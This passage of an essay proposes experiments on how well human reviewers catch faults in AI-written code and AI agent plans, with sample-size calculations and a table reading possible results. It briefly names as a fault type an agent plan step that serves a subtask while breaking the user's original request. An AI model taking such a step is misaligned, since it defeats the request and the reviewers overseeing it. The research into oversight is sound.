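A misplaced `else` can't occur in flat code, so researchers would have to study that fault separately, for example by comparing code nested two levels deep with code nested five deep.

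In *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, Feitelson (2021) describes a scheme that sorts faults into six types, such as control, computation and data. Ideally the researchers would collect faults from real AI-written code and use each type about as often as it occurs there. They should also keep the rule on the screen, so that the results don't depend on whether participants remember it.

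Each reviewer should see only one kind of author label, either an AI agent or a colleague of unstated seniority. The survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) always asked about human pull requests before AI ones, on the same page, and the paper warns that this may have made people think more about authorship than they normally would. The researchers should also ask at the end whether reviewers noticed the label. Butler and colleagues didn't ask, and only 28 of 238 written responses to AI-labeled code mentioned AI.

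Half the reviewers should get ample time and half a tight limit. The nested and flat functions should be in separately timed blocks, so that slow reading of the nested code doesn't use up the time for the flat code. The order of the blocks should be random because reviewers may speed up with practice. In Ajami and colleagues' game, people got about 0.75 seconds faster with each question, so five questions of practice changed their speed more than the difference between flat and nested snippets did.

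All participants must have the same access to AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers, 82% of whom had used AI for review. Banning AI tools would make the experiment cleaner but less like developers' normal work, so a second experiment could allow them.

Reviewers should give a verdict on every function they reach. Duma and colleagues had to count pull requests without comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review. A report on a faulty function should count as a hit only if it identifies the fault. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* used the same standard to measure "defect lifetime", the time until a reviewer's comment correctly identifies a defect. The researchers should also count false alarms and distinguish functions that no reviewer reached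 from faults that a reviewer missed.

### How many reviewers it would take

To compare two proportions p₁ and p₂, the number of independent observations needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For error rates of 11.9% and 18.6%, n is about 450. Ajami and colleagues had 244 answers about the flat snippets and 113 about the nested ones. By the same approximation, that gave them about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

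Several answers from one person tell researchers less than the same number from different people. If each person answers k questions at a single depth, and the correlation between one person's answers is ρ, the number of answers has to grow by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

If each person gives eight answers and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so each group needs about 760 answers from about 95 people. If everyone sees both depths, differences in ability largely cancel out and the experiment may need fewer.

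The share of faults caught is likely to be closer to 50% than the error rates were, and proportions near 50% vary more by chance. Detecting a gap of the same size would then take about 870 faulty functions per group.

The most important questions for oversight are whether nesting depth reduces detection more for faults spread across lines than for faults on one line, and whether it reduces detection more when time is short. These questions are even harder to answer. If the reductions differ by 10 percentage points, detecting that difference takes about 785 faulty functions in each of four combinations, such as nested or flat code with either kind of fault.

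About 390 reviewers would be enough if each checked 24 functions, 8 of them faulty, with two faulty functions for each combination of depth and fault location. The same reviewers would cover the question about time, because half would work under each time limit and each would see four faulty functions at each depth. The experiment would be too small to show whether all these factors interact at once.

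This is a lot of professionals, but not an impossible number. Butler and colleagues recruited 447 engineers in four weeks, although each reviewed only four pieces of code. Ajami and colleagues got 40 responses in more than a week from a request without a deadline, then 180 in three days after emailing that they needed the results by Tuesday.

### What the results would mean

| Result | What it would favour |
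|---|---|
| Fewer hits in nested code even with ample time, mainly for faults spread across lines | The memory explanation, and a limit on depth |
| Equal hits with ample time, but fewer in nested code when time is short | The view that depth mainly costs time; either flatter code or longer reviews would help |
| Equal hits and equal reading times | The rival explanation; a limit on depth would do little |
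| More hits in nested code | The view that structure helps people find their way |
| Fewer hits and fewer false alarms in nested code | A change in how readily reviewers report faults, perhaps with no change in sensitivity |

With 390 reviewers, a result of "no difference" would be informative, because the margin of error for the overall effect of depth on hits would be about 3.5 percentage points if answers from the same person were independent.

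If nesting depth affected error detection only in code labeled as AI-written, the label must have changed how people read the nested functions, since the code would be identical with or without the label. A company could then try changing what reviewers see about the author before changing how its agents write.

### The same test with plans

For plans, the researchers could write the same steps at one level or at three. Deleting a nested plan's headings would remove information as well as depth, so each step in the flat version should state its purpose, as in "try the copied access rules on ten accounts, to check that they work".

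The plans would need three kinds of fault: an error within a single subtask, a conflict between subtasks, and a step that serves its parent task but violates the original request. Some reviewers should see every step, while others should start with the subtasks collapsed. Recording which subtasks they open would help separate faults they never saw from faults they read and approved.

A plan is also harder to verify than a function. Researchers can test a function on every relevant case, but to check a plan they would have to carry it out on a copy of the company's server or ask several experts to judge it. Feitelson recommends deciding in advance how to settle disagreements between judges, for example by a two-to-one vote.

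Plans take longer to check than short functions. If each reviewer had time for only eight plans, four of them faulty and covering both depths and the first two kinds of fault, detecting the same 10-point difference would take about 785 reviewers instead of 390. Testing faults that break the original request would take still more. A sensible first experiment would omit the author labels and the tight time limit, and test whether depth affects the share of faults people catch when they have as long as they need.
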